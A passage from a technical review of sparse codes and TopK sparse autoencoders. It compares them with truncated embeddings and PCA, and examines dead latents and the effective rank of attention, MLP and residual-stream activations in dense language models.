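|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.81 | 44.17 | 58.34 |
| 4 | 40.83 | 52.94 | 61.01 |
| 8 | 47.09 | 58.19 | 63.76 |
| 16 | 51.85 | 61.38 | 65.22 |
| 64 | 61.47 | 66.68 | 68.08 |
| 256 | 66.37 | 67.76 | 68.55 |

CSRv2 is an improved training recipe that uses labelled pairs for the contrastive loss, lowers k gradually and adjusts the underlying model. Its two-unit codes score 58.34, compared with 56.37 for truncated embeddings with 32 entries.

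Some of the gap may come from how the truncated model was trained. Its training data seems, from the appendix, to have been a mixed corpus of about a million pairs, while the sparse codes were trained on the training sets of each task type. Giving the shortest lengths more weight in the MRL loss raised the truncated model's two-entry scores from 34.84 to 45.08 in classification accuracy and from 16.63 to 24.48 in retrieval. CSRv2 still leads by a wide margin, with 71.59 and 37.48.

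The result is less surprising given that most of these tasks compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them. Embeddings with two fixed dimensions are then points on a circle. A two-unit sparse code has about 134 million possible pairs of active units, and two inputs with no active unit in common have a similarity of exactly zero. One fixed dimension is even more limiting, since cosine similarity can then only be 1 or −1. At k = 1, CSRv2 scores 42.43 and truncation scores 19.52, although a one-unit code does little more than sort the inputs into clusters.

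Dead latents can limit the rank of sparse codes. On the ImageNet embeddings, Guo and colleagues found that about 70% of CSR's latents were dead at k = 4 and about 90% at k = 2, despite Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss for reviving them. On the text retrieval tasks, CSR scored slightly lower than truncation at k = 2 (16.14 against 16.63) and k = 4 (23.54 against 24.55).

To reduce the number of dead latents, Guo and colleagues start at k = 64 and lower it steadily over the first 70% of training, much as Makhzani and Frey had done for their k-sparse autoencoders. Together with labelled pairs, this reduced the share of dead latents at k = 2 to about 20%. Reviving latents isn't enough by itself. Lowering k gradually without labels raised the average text score at k = 2 by only about one point, compared with about nine for both changes together. *PUMA* (2026), which builds TopK codes for image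 and text search on a frozen model, also lowers k gradually and adds a step to revive inactive latents.

Dead latents limit the number of dimensions a code can use. But if 90% of 8,192 latents are dead, about 820 remain, which is 410 times k. Even the worst-trained of these codes could therefore span far more than two dimensions.

Dead latents also seem to explain why the plain SAE did worse than truncation in image–text search with 64 active dimensions. Wen and colleagues used a model with 512-dimensional embeddings and measured how often the correct caption was among the five nearest to an image from the MS COCO dataset. With 256 active dimensions, the plain SAE did better than truncation (71.21% against 67.12%). With 64, it did worse (56.30% against 62.61%), and CSR was about level with truncation at 62.75%. The number of dead latents rose sharply as k fell, which left fewer units to choose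 from for each input.

### Principal components and sparse autoencoders

Accuracy is an indirect measure, because a code can lose much of the embedding without lowering accuracy on a task. Reconstruction error allows a stricter test. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the k perpendicular directions that capture the most variance. *Position* (2025) notes that PCA minimises the reconstruction error of a linear autoencoder. No code whose reconstructions all lie in one k-dimensional subspace can have a lower error, however complicated its encoder is, because the best reconstruction within a subspace is the perpendicular projection onto it. So if a TopK SAE with k active latents has a lower error than PCA with k components, its reconstructions must span more than k dimensions.

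Delisle and Tan (2026) made this comparison for nine language models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They recorded the residual stream at the middle layer of each model on Wikipedia text and trained TopK SAEs with k = 64 and four latents per residual stream dimension. The table gives the percentage of variance that each method fails to reconstruct, excluding variance along the largest principal component, which would otherwise dominate the scores.

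| Model | Width | SAE latents | 64 fixed components | 64 components chosen per token | TopK SAE, k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 3,072 | 54.5 | 36.2 | 14.1 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 2,048 | 33.6 | 21.1 | 11.6 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 3,072 | 43.9 | 30.4 | 15.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 8,192 | 66.0 | 52.8 | 22.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 16,384 | 74.5 | 63.9 | 28.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 16,384 | 69.3 | 58.5 | 24.7 |
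| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 14,336 | 59.5 | 47.2 | 31.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 9,216 | 52.3 | 42.6 | 20.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 14,336 | 52.2 | 43.5 | 21.0 |

In every model, 64 fixed components leave 1.9 to 3.9 times as much variance unexplained as the SAE does. The comparison slightly favours PCA, because the SAE has to use some of its 64 latents on the largest component and PCA doesn't. This matters most in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the SAE's unexplained share fell from 31.6% to 21.2% when Delisle and Tan removed that component before training.

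These figures also give a lower bound on the number of dimensions that the SAE's reconstructions span. In GPT-2, the first 64 principal components capture 45.5% of the variance, an average of about 0.71% each. PCA ranks components by variance, so each later component captures at most that much. A fixed subspace would therefore need at least 121 dimensions to match the SAE's 85.9%. The same calculation gives at least 157 dimensions for Llama-3.1-8B. The true numbers are probably much higher, since later components usually capture far less variance each than the first 64.

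Delisle and Tan measured how much worse the models' predictions become when an SAE's output replaces the residual stream. GPT-2's loss, for example, rose by 0.081 from 3.958. They give no such figure for PCA, so the comparison with PCA covers only variance.

### Choosing directions for each input

The fifth column of the table shows a version of PCA that keeps the 64 components with the largest coefficients for each token, instead of the same 64 every time. Its directions are still perpendicular, and it has no more of them than the residual stream has dimensions. This separates two reasons for the SAE's lower error, which are that it chooses directions for each token and that it has a larger set of directions that need not be perpendicular. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used a similar baseline but scored interpretability rather than reconstruction.

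Choosing components for each token accounts for 23% to 57% of the SAE's improvement over fixed PCA, depending on the model. The rest comes from the dictionary, which has four times as many directions, learned so that a few of them can reconstruct each token.

Choosing which units to keep for each input can preserve more than keeping the same dimensions for every input. Suppose every input is a positive or negative multiple of one of 100 perpendicular directions, all equally common and equally strong. Keeping one fixed direction captures 1% of the variance. A code that keeps only the coefficient with the largest absolute value reconstructs every input exactly, because the inputs lie on a union of 100 one-dimensional subspaces, one for each direction.

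The advantage of choosing directions for each input is much smaller when the data have no such structure. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) shows that when variation is spread evenly over n perpendicular directions, keeping the K largest coefficients captures at most about (K log n)/n of it, or about 13% for n = 4,096 and K = 64. A direct calculation for Gaussian data gives 12%, over seven times the 1.6% captured by 64 fixed directions. The 75% that an SAE captures in Llama-3.1-8B therefore reflects structure in the activations that a sparse code can use, not just the freedom to choose directions for each input.

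### Codes built on a finished encoder

These comparisons are strong evidence against claim (b), but they provide little evidence about claim (c), that training with TopK tends to produce a low-dimensional subspace. In almost all of them, TopK acts on a copy of the activations from a dense model that has already been trained. The SAE can use any width, its decoder only has to reconstruct a vector, and no later layer of the model learns to use its latents. A transformer with sparse layers has to compute with its sparse vectors, and training can change both what the layers before the TopK produce and which units TopK keeps.

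The full version of CSRv2 comes slightly closer to testing sparse layers, because Guo and colleagues train the embedding model with TopK applied to its output. This raised the average score at k = 2 from 53.25 to 58.34 but changed the number of dead latents little. The layers inside the model remained dense, and Guo and colleagues don't measure the rank of either the codes or the layers. Takahashi and colleagues' models are still better evidence on sparse layers, because their perplexity improved with width while k stayed at 64.

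### What the sparse code costs

The active dimension counts only the numbers used in a calculation. A truncated embedding always keeps the first k entries, so their positions don't need to be stored. A sparse code has to store the position of each active latent as well as its value. With 16,384 latents, each position takes 14 bits, so an entry takes 46 bits with a 32-bit value or 30 bits with a 16-bit value.

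On ImageNet, a CSR code with 8 active latents out of 8,192 needs 360 bits, including 13 bits for the position of each active latent. Its accuracy is 67.78%, about the same as the 67.91% of a truncated embedding with 16 entries, which needs 512 bits. The sparse code has half as many active dimensions but takes about 70% of the storage.

Guo and colleagues compare the two kinds of code at what they call a fixed memory cost, but their bit counts leave out the positions. For example, they count two 32-bit values as 64 bits, with nothing for the two positions. The undercount is largest for their "binary" sparse code with 64 active latents. The ReLU makes every active value positive, so a single bit per value carries no information, and the code consists entirely of positions. The table adds 14 bits for each position.

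| Code | Bits as published | Bits with positions | Classification | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRv2, 2 active, 32-bit values | 64 | 92 | 71.59 | 41.29 | 37.48 |
| CSRv2, 4 active, 16-bit values | 64 | 120 | 73.05 | 42.46 | 38.19 |
| CSRv2, 64 active, binary | 64 | 896 | 74.12 | 44.53 | 40.28 |
| Truncated to 64 entries, binary | 64 | 64 | 64.48 | 40.04 | 27.61 |
| Truncated to 128 entries, binary | 128 | 128 | 72.54 | 44.37 | 29.15 |

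A more efficient encoding could store the 64 positions in about 600 bits, still more than nine times the published figure. The fairest comparison is between the second and last rows, which use 120 and 128 bits. At these sizes, the two codes do about equally well on classification, truncation does better on clustering, and the sparse code does much better on retrieval. So the sparse code's advantage at equal storage depends on the task and is much smaller than a comparison at equal k suggests.

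PCA still explains less variance than the SAE after the same correction. With 16-bit values, 64 active latents in the Llama-3.1-8B SAE take 1,920 bits per token, as much as 120 PCA coefficients. By the argument used above for GPT-2, 120 components leave at least 42% of the variance unexplained, compared with 24.7% for the SAE.

The dictionary is the larger storage requirement. The decoder of that SAE holds 16,384 directions of 4,096 numbers each, or about 67 million numbers, 256 times as many as 64 principal components need. The system stores the dictionary only once, so its storage per token is small when there are many tokens. Embedding search needs only an encoder of the same size, not the decoder. Guo and colleagues found that applying the encoder added 19 seconds to the 44 hours their model took to embed a million texts.

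A comparison at equal k means little without the dictionary size. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible vector. In practice the gains from width are gradual. The formula they fitted to their GPT-4 SAEs gives an unexplained share of about 0.47 at k = 64 with 16,384 latents and about 0.37 with 131,072. This eightfold increase in width adds only three bits to the index of each active latent. Delisle and Tan saw a similar pattern in GPT-2, where doubling the number of latents to 6,144 reduced the unexplained share from 14.9% to 13.1%, while doubling k to 128 reduced it to 11.3%. For the embeddings of Wen and colleagues, accuracy peaked at four times as many latents as input dimensions and fell beyond that, especially at small k.

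Sparse codes can be faster to search than truncated embeddings, even though they take more storage per active entry. Comparing two sparse codes requires multiplying only the latents active in both, rather than all k pairs of entries. In a database of a million entries, Guo and colleagues measured 0.23 milliseconds per query for sparse codes with k = 2 and 1.40 for truncated embeddings with two entries. At k = 64, the times were closer, at 3.2 milliseconds for sparse codes and 4.0 for truncated embeddings.

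Wen and colleagues report that comparing 512 queries with the ImageNet training set takes about 1.3 billion multiplications with two-entry embeddings but only 320,000 with codes that have two active units out of 8,192. The second count is exactly k²/m per pair of codes, the average number of active units two codes share if each code's active units are chosen at random and all m units are used equally. If 90% of the units were dead, as Guo and colleagues found at k = 2, codes would overlap at least ten times as often, so the published count probably describes ideal, evenly spread codes rather than trained ones. Both the speed and the rank of a sparse code depend on how evenly training spreads activations over the units.

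## Effective rank in transformers trained without TopK

A low effective rank in a TopK transformer would support claim (c), that training with TopK tends to produce a low-dimensional subspace, only if a matching dense model had a higher effective rank. Dense models have no single typical value for comparison, because some of their vectors use far fewer directions than others, and the count also depends on the measure and the amount of text.

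### Attention outputs and MLP outputs

The most thorough measurements come from Wang and colleagues, who compared attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream in dense models, mainly GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They summarise the effective rank as about 60% of the model's width for attention outputs and about 90% for the other two. Five separate samples of 10 million tokens from one layer gave almost the same effective rank (2,523 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4).

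In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the gap is large at every depth they list:

| Layer (counting from 0) | Attention output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,351 (57%) | 3,664 (89%) |
| 15 | 2,506 (61%) | 3,611 (88%) |
| 23 | 2,654 (65%) | 3,634 (89%) |

Wang and colleagues also tested how many directions the model needs for its predictions. They set one activation to zero, which raises the model's loss, and then put back only its n leading directions. The score is

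fraction of loss recovered = (loss at zero − loss with n directions) / (loss at zero − original loss).

In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, recovering 99% takes 39.1% of the directions (about 1,600) for attention outputs, 95.3% for MLP outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream. The residual stream needs nearly all of its directions even though one percent of the damage is a much larger allowance there than for an attention output. Setting the residual stream to zero erases everything the model has computed up to that layer, while setting one attention output to zero removes a single update.

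The 60% and 90% figures hold less well outside the main results. These are middle-layer effective ranks for other combinations of model and text, with percentages of the model's width:

| Model | Text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Mixed English | 515 (67%) | 703 (92%) | 656 (85%) |
| Pythia-160M | Mixed English | 434 (57%) | 594 (77%) | 662 (86%) |
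| Pythia-2.8B | Mixed English | 1,670 (65%) | 2,252 (88%) | 2,327 (91%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Mixed English | 1,122 (44%) | 1,485 (58%) | 990 (39%) |
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 2,356 (58%) | 3,558 (87%) | 3,140 (77%) |
| Qwen3-8B | Code from GitHub | 2,410 (59%) | 3,495 (85%) | 2,000 (49%) |

Attention outputs have a lower effective rank than MLP outputs in every row. But in Qwen3-4B, and in Qwen3-8B on code, the residual stream has a lower effective rank than either. Changing the text from Chinese to code lowered the effective rank of Qwen3-8B's residual stream by more than a third but barely changed that of its MLP outputs. A few directions with very high variance could explain this, since Delisle and Tan found that a single component dominated the residual stream of an earlier Qwen model. A TopK model with an effective rank of 40% of its width would not be unusual compared with Qwen3-4B.

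*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) also reports low-rank attention outputs in Llama 3 models. It uses the stable rank, which is the sum of the covariance eigenvalues divided by the largest one. The stable rank never exceeds the participation ratio and depends heavily on the largest eigenvalue, so its values aren't comparable with the 60% figure. The agreement is still useful because the two teams chose different measures.

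### Why attention outputs lose dimensions

Each attention head writes into a subspace of the residual stream that has at most as many dimensions as the head's output vector. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each layer with 128 dimensions each, for a total of 4,096, which equals the model's width. The heads in a layer can therefore fill the residual stream only if their subspaces don't overlap. Any overlap leaves some directions with little or no variance.

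Wang and colleagues attribute the low rank to this overlap in the abstract of the final conference version. In their preprint, they give more emphasis to the output projection matrix, the learned d × d matrix that multiplies the joined head outputs. The two explanations are compatible because that matrix determines which subspace each head writes into.

The preprint separates the contribution of the heads from that of the matrix. Let Z be the joined head outputs, W the output projection matrix and e a direction in the residual stream of length 1. If v = We, then

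variance of the attention output along e = (variance of Z along the direction of v) × ‖v‖².

A direction can therefore be weak because the heads vary little along it, or because the matrix shrinks it. Wang and colleagues found that the heads mostly determine the strongest directions, while the weakest are weak mainly because the matrix shrinks them.

Some of this shrinkage would happen even without training. If the head outputs varied equally in all directions and the matrix had independent random entries, the standard formula for the singular values of large random matrices would give an effective rank of about 80% of the width. So multiplying by a square matrix could cause roughly half of the shortfall from 100% to 60%, and training would account for the rest. An MLP's output matrix isn't square, since it maps down to d from a hidden layer that is often about four times as wide. The same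 calculation gives over 95% for it, which may partly explain why MLP outputs have a higher effective rank.

*Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It argues that specialisation doesn't shrink any individual head's subspace, so the combined output can lose rank only when the subspaces overlap. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that specialised heads tend to align with one another.

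This explanation does not involve sparse activations, since the models have no TopK and both their head outputs and attention outputs are dense vectors. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in models with different position encodings, and with and without grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. Their practical concern was the many dead features in SAEs fitted to attention outputs. A comparison with TopK models should use attention outputs from both kinds of model, because comparing a TopK model's low-rank attention output with a dense model's high-rank residual stream would reproduce a gap that already exists within dense models.

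### Nearly one direction, or hundreds

The choice of measure can matter even more than the choice of vector. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports final-layer participation ratios of 1.4 for GPT-2 small and 1.17 for GPT-2 medium. In the medium model, a single direction holds 90% of the variance. By these numbers alone, the representation would seem almost one-dimensional.

The effective rank of the same data could easily be in the hundreds. In a layer of width 768, like GPT-2 small's, if one direction has 84.5% of the variance and the other 767 share the rest equally, the participation ratio is 1.4. The dominant direction's singular value is only about 65 times as large as each of the others, so it makes up about 8% of the sum of singular values, and the effective rank is about 600. In a real layer, the variance would decay across the other directions, which would lower the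 effective rank, but it would still be far above the participation ratio.

The larger number better reflects how many directions the model needs for its predictions. Keeping only the 32 leading directions of the final layer raised GPT-2's perplexity from 29.3 to 269. Hundreds of directions with very little variance also mattered. Pythia and Qwen models spread their variance more evenly at the final layer but needed about as many directions. A participation ratio near 1 in a TopK model would therefore be weak evidence that the model uses few of its dimensions, because a dense model can have the same ratio and still depend on hundreds of them.

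A similar difference probably explains a result that seems to contradict Wang and colleagues. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) finds that the vectors each layer of a Llama model adds to the residual stream cluster in about 500 to 800 of its 4,096 dimensions. The count is based on the share of variance that the leading directions explain, so it largely ignores weak directions, which the effective rank includes. It also uses only 4,096 tokens. By the sample-size formula of Chun and colleagues, a layer with a true participation ratio of 1,000 would measure about 800 on that many tokens, and the similarity between neighbouring tokens would lower the measurement further.

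### Sparse activations that use most of the units

Many dense transformers have sparse MLP activations even without an imposed limit. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* gives the best-known measurements. In T5-Base, an encoder–decoder language model with ReLU units, about half of the MLP's hidden units are active for each token at the start of training. By the end, the average is 2.7%, or about 83 of the 3,072 units in a layer.

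Recent models that use a squared ReLU also show this pattern. *BitSparse* (2026) finds that 92.7% of the hidden values are zero in Nemotron-H-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that mixes attention with other kinds of layer. The least sparse of 256 batches of text had 91.8% zeros. In a GPT model with 162 million parameters, the share of zeros rose quickly from about 50% to 82% during training.

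*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* recorded how often each unit in the first encoder layer of T5-Base fired over 409,600 tokens. A few units fired on about half of the tokens, and about 93.5% fired on fewer than 10%. No unit was dead, and 99% fired on more than 1% of tokens, so the sparsity did not come from most units being dead. The other layers looked similar.

These frequencies give a rough estimate of the participation ratio, using the earlier formula for units that fire independently with zero-mean values. Under the pessimistic assumption that the busiest 6.5% of units each fire on half of the tokens and the rest on only 1%, the participation ratio is about 330. It would be higher if the rest fired more often. The formula is only a guide because ReLU activations are never negative, but it shows how a layer with sparse activations and very uneven firing can still have an effective rank in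 the hundreds.

The team also tested whether sparsity reflects simple structure in the data. They trained image transformers on random labels and on images of random pixels, and the activations still became sparse. With entirely random labels, fewer than 10% of units in each layer were active. Random pixels have no low-dimensional structure, so sparse activations don't require low-dimensional inputs. The team suspects that the training process causes the sparsity, because in a simplified model the first gradient steps push the activations down.

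Wider layers had a lower percentage of active units but more of them in total. A TopK model with a fixed k can't adjust in this way, which is one difference between imposed and natural sparsity.

### Units per token, per text and per batch

In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Wild and Anderson (2024) studied how the number of active units grows with the amount of text. They trained a six-layer ReLU language model with 32,768 hidden units in each MLP, then counted the units that fired on an average token, at least once in a 512-token sequence, and at least once in a batch of 16 sequences (8,192 tokens).

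| Layer | Per token | Per sequence | Per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 58.8% | 71.0% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 73.0% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% |

The last layer is among the sparsest per token but uses the most units over a batch. About 980 of its units fire on an average token, and about 31,300 fire on at least one token in the batch. The number of units active per token is therefore a poor guide to how much of the layer is in use. Across the six layers, Wild and Anderson found a weak negative correlation (−0.15) between the per-token and batch counts.

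The middle column shows that only 58% of the units in the last layer fire at least once in 512 tokens. If every unit fired independently on 3% of tokens, practically all of them would, so the text must influence which units are available. Units that fire together on particular kinds of text can lower the participation ratio even when nearly all of them fire somewhere, as the fixed groups in the worked example did. Wild and Anderson counted units, not directions, so their results give an upper bound on the rank but don't show how close a layer comes to it.

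The first layer is different, and it resembles the dominant-unit pattern that Abbasi and colleagues described in k-winner networks. The share of its units active over a batch fell from 97% to 13.3% during training. That is still about 4,360 of 32,768 units, more than the width of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream. Of the first-layer units that fire at all in a sequence, the most active tenth fire on at least 94.6% of its tokens, compared with 6.9% in the last layer. This happened with a plain ReLU and no TopK, so finding a few dominant units in the first layer of a TopK transformer would not show that TopK had caused them.

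The peak learning rate strongly affected how many units the first layer used over a batch. The layer used 37.4% of its units at a rate of 0.001 and 13.3% at 0.003, the rate that gave the best performance.

Two further experiments tested whether the model needed the idle units. At step 50,000 of a million, Wild and Anderson permanently switched off every unit that hadn't fired in the current batch, about 30% of all units. The model was as accurate as in an unmodified run, which suggests that the idle units would have stayed idle. Switching off the same number of units at random made performance collapse.

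In the other experiment, Wild and Anderson trained a new model whose layers had only as many units as the first model had ended up using. Each layer again left a similar share of its units idle. The first layer, for example, used 22.7% of its units in the first model and 18.2% of its smaller number in the new one. The new model also performed substantially worse. They suggest that each layer can use only a certain fraction of its randomly initialised units, however many it has. If so, the number of live units would depend on the initialisation and the optimiser as much as on the number of dimensions the task requires.

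Most current language models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, and their hidden values are rarely exactly zero. Szatkowski and colleagues computed the effective rank of MLP activations in several sizes of two such model families, Gemma and Llama, on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. The effective rank was a smaller fraction of the layer's width in larger models. They interpret this as greater redundancy, which would allow more units to be skipped.

 

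The trend may partly reflect sample size, because a fixed amount of text lowers the count more in a wide layer than in a narrow one. Wang and colleagues' output measurements also show the opposite trend in the Pythia family, where the larger model has the higher percentage for all three kinds of vector.

### High rank without good performance

One reason to care about low rank is that it may make models worse. Earlier research on the Pythia models linked poor performance to a low effective rank in the unembedding matrix, which turns the last layer's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer et al., 2026) tested this link by training 108 small models, with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings, while varying the amount of training text, the batch size, the learning rate and the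 weight decay (a pull towards smaller weights).

Models with a higher effective rank generally had a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, the effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% of its maximum. Several models with a high effective rank performed badly, and these had trained on relatively little text (8 or 32 billion tokens) with large batches of 256 or 512.

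Their high rank is less surprising given where training starts. An unembedding matrix with independent random entries has almost the maximum effective rank, because it has many more rows than columns. A matrix that has learned little can stay close to that state. Kulkarni and colleagues similarly think that very large batches can leave the matrix with high rank but little information, much like a randomly initialised one.

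Some of the smallest models, trained with low weight decay, were exceptions in the other direction and performed well despite an extremely low effective rank. However, they performed much worse after the team quantized them, which means storing the weights with fewer bits. The low rank seems to have made these models sensitive to quantization without making them bad at predicting text.

Pythia-14M's loss gets worse near the end of training, just as the effective rank of its unembedding matrix drops sharply. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a model with the same configuration, except that attention and the MLP ran one after the other instead of in parallel, and neither the loss nor the rank deteriorated. When they trained this sequential version on less text with a batch size of 32, its effective rank was much lower, but its loss still didn't deteriorate. Low effective rank alone therefore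 doesn't explain why Pythia-14M's loss got worse.

Training settings affected the rank more consistently than the rank predicted performance. Larger batches and stronger weight decay both raised it. The team's explanation is that small batches lower the rank because a few frequent tokens dominate the gradients and push the rows of the matrix in similar directions. A comparison between a TopK model and a dense one would need to match these settings, because a difference in batch size could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of TopK.

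The unembedding matrix consists of weights, so its rank is not the rank of the activations. Kulkarni and colleagues also measured the effective rank of the last layer's vectors across inputs. It was substantially higher than that of the unembedding matrix, varied less between models, and showed little correlation with the matrix's effective rank. It also did not reliably predict performance. Xie and colleagues' sparse attention and Takahashi and colleagues' TopK models lost some quality, but on this evidence one can't infer a low rank from that loss.

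### One text and a whole corpus

The effective ranks from Wang and colleagues all describe millions of tokens from many documents. A single text uses fewer directions. In *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space* (2024), the pseudonymous LessWrong author tailcalled describes an informal experiment to find out how many. Tailcalled ran a short text about the meaning of life through Llama-3-8B, stacked the vectors for every token at all 32 layers into one matrix, and then projected every layer's update onto the n leading directions of that matrix. With n = 1,886 out of 4,096, the model gave the text as high a probability as it did without the projection.

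That number is hard to interpret because the text has only about 70 tokens. Across 32 layers, they give roughly 2,300 vectors, which can't span more than that many dimensions. The result may depend as much on the length of the text as on the model.

For four texts, the overlap between each pair of subspaces was within about 1% of that expected for random subspaces of the same sizes. Two random 1,886-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space share the equivalent of 1,886² / 4,096, or about 870, dimensions. The author then repeated the procedure with 1,291 texts that the model had generated without a prompt, most of them maths problems. Even the least-used direction belonged to the subspaces of about half of the texts, and the most-used one to nearly all of them. So although many directions were unnecessary for any given text, the texts together used all 4,096.

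These numbers don't support the word "random" in the title. If the 1,291 subspaces were random, every direction would belong to about the same number of them, within a few dozen. The counts ranged from about 625 to nearly 1,291, so some directions are common to almost all texts. The author calls the work "kind of a null result" from a few days of experiments on one model, and it deserves no more weight than that.

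Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, measured single prompts more systematically, in 14 models from the Pythia, SmolLM, Qwen and Mistral families. For each prompt and layer, Eliasof subtracts the average over the prompt's tokens and computes how strongly each pair of tokens varies together. The resulting matrix has one row and one column per token. Apart from a constant factor, its nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of the usual covariance matrix, so it gives the number of directions that one prompt's tokens use. (Eliasof applies the entropy formula to the eigenvalues, not the singular values.)

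On 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, the effective rank within a prompt fell to a minimum in the middle layers and rose again towards the end. The dip emerged only during training. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the corpus-wide effective rank of the residual stream is almost the same at layers 7, 15 and 23. These results come from different models and somewhat different measures, but one would expect this contrast if each prompt narrows to a few directions that differ between prompts.

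A model with thousands of low-dimensional features could still fill its whole residual stream. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) suggests that mentioning the Space Needle may activate one subspace that encodes its location and another that encodes its use as an observatory. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, model each activation as a sum of a few low-dimensional features from a much larger set. In the dense model Mistral-7B, they found that the months of the year lie in calendar order on a ring, which needs only two dimensions, and that moving an activation around the ring changes which month the model predicts.

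## TopK sparse autoencoders fitted to low-rank activations

When a model's activations vary mostly in a few directions, a TopK sparse autoencoder (SAE) fitted to them tends to have many dead latents. This is one well-documented link between low rank and TopK, but it runs in the opposite direction to claim (c). An SAE can't change the activations it is fitted to, so when low effective rank appears alongside a TopK SAE with mostly dead latents, the low rank came first and TopK did not cause it.

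### Dead latents and effective rank

Wang and colleagues found effective ranks of about 60% of the width for attention outputs and 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. They compared these ranks with the number of dead latents in Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. Each SAE has 32,768 latents, of which about 50 are active for each token. Only the SAEs for attention outputs, at every layer, and for the MLP outputs of the last two layers had many dead latents. These activations also had the lowest effective ranks.

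The team then trained its own SAEs on the same model with several values of k and several widths. With 32,768 latents, the percentages of dead latents were:

| Activations | Effective rank | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 7 | 2,351 | 90.3 | 75.7 | 57.0 |
| Attention output, layer 15 | 2,506 | 79.9 | 54.7 | 25.6 |
| Attention output, layer 23 | 2,654 | 70.5 | 56.7 | 39.0 |
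| Residual stream, layer 7 | 3,664 | 6.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Residual stream, layer 15 | 3,611 | 45.7 | 8.0 | 0.1 |
| Residual stream, layer 23 | 3,634 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Effective rank separates the attention outputs from the residual stream well, but within either group it predicts little about the share of dead latents. The three residual-stream ranks are within 1.5% of each other, yet at k = 32 the share of dead latents ranges from 0.3% to 45.7%. The attention output of layer 23 has a higher effective rank than that of layer 15, and it has more dead latents at k = 64 and k = 128. So the share of dead latents must also depend on something other than effective rank.

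An extreme case shows why low rank could leave latents dead. If the activations, after centring, vary along a single direction, a latent's raw value is the activation's position along that direction times the latent's weight for it. TopK then always selects the k latents with the most positive weights on one side of the centre, and the k with the most negative weights on the other. With k = 64, only 128 of 32,768 latents could ever fire, so 99.6% would be dead. With more directions, the order of the latents by raw value changes more from input to input, and more of them are selected at some point.

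### Starting the latents in the active subspace

An SAE's latents normally start in random directions. If the activations vary mostly within 768 of their 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has on average only 19% of its squared length in that subspace. Most of each latent's weight is then spent on directions where little happens. Wang and colleagues' remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, changes only the starting point:

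1. Collect a sample of activations and subtract their mean.
2. Find the 768 directions in which the sample varies most, using a singular value decomposition.
3. Draw the decoder's columns at random and project each one onto the subspace of those 768 directions.
4. Set the encoder to the transpose of the decoder and train as usual.

Training can later move the latents out of the subspace. The choice of 768 isn't critical, since values from 256 to 2,048 worked acceptably on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

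For the attention output of that layer, a standard SAE with 32,768 latents and k = 50 had about 16,100 dead latents. The auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues, which reactivates dead latents, reduced this to 55, and the new initialisation reduced it to 4. Reconstruction improved much less. The unexplained share of the activations was 33.4% for the standard SAE, 32.2% with the auxiliary loss and 31.7% with the new initialisation.

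The best-known result comes from an SAE with a million latents, where the share of dead latents fell from 87% to below 1%. At this size, the new initialisation alone gave better reconstructions than the auxiliary loss but left more latents dead, so the team also replaced the Adam optimiser with SparseAdam. SparseAdam updates a latent's weights and momentum only when the latent receives a gradient, which avoids the stale updates that Bricken and colleagues had blamed for dead units in small TopK networks. The fall in dead latents is therefore evidence about the optimiser as well as about low rank.

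The correlation across Llama Scope is weak evidence of causation, because attention outputs differ from the residual stream in many ways besides their rank. The initialisation experiments are stronger evidence. Starting the latents in a random subspace of the same size made the SAE worse on every measure, so a smaller subspace helps only if it is the right one. On the residual stream, where the effective rank is high, the method made little difference.

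However, the intervention changed the SAE's starting weights, not the rank of the activations. It shows that latents often die when they are poorly initialized. Low rank could plausibly explain this, but so could other factors. Wang and colleagues describe the causal mechanism as unresolved.

Even with this method, about 5,300 latents stayed dead at layer 7, where the effective rank is lowest. The method also gave little benefit when k started high and decreased during training, a schedule Makhzani and Frey had used to reduce dead units. In SAEs with a different activation function, the team saw latents drift out of the active subspace during a long early phase with many active latents, and the same may happen with TopK.

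### Activations with a large mean

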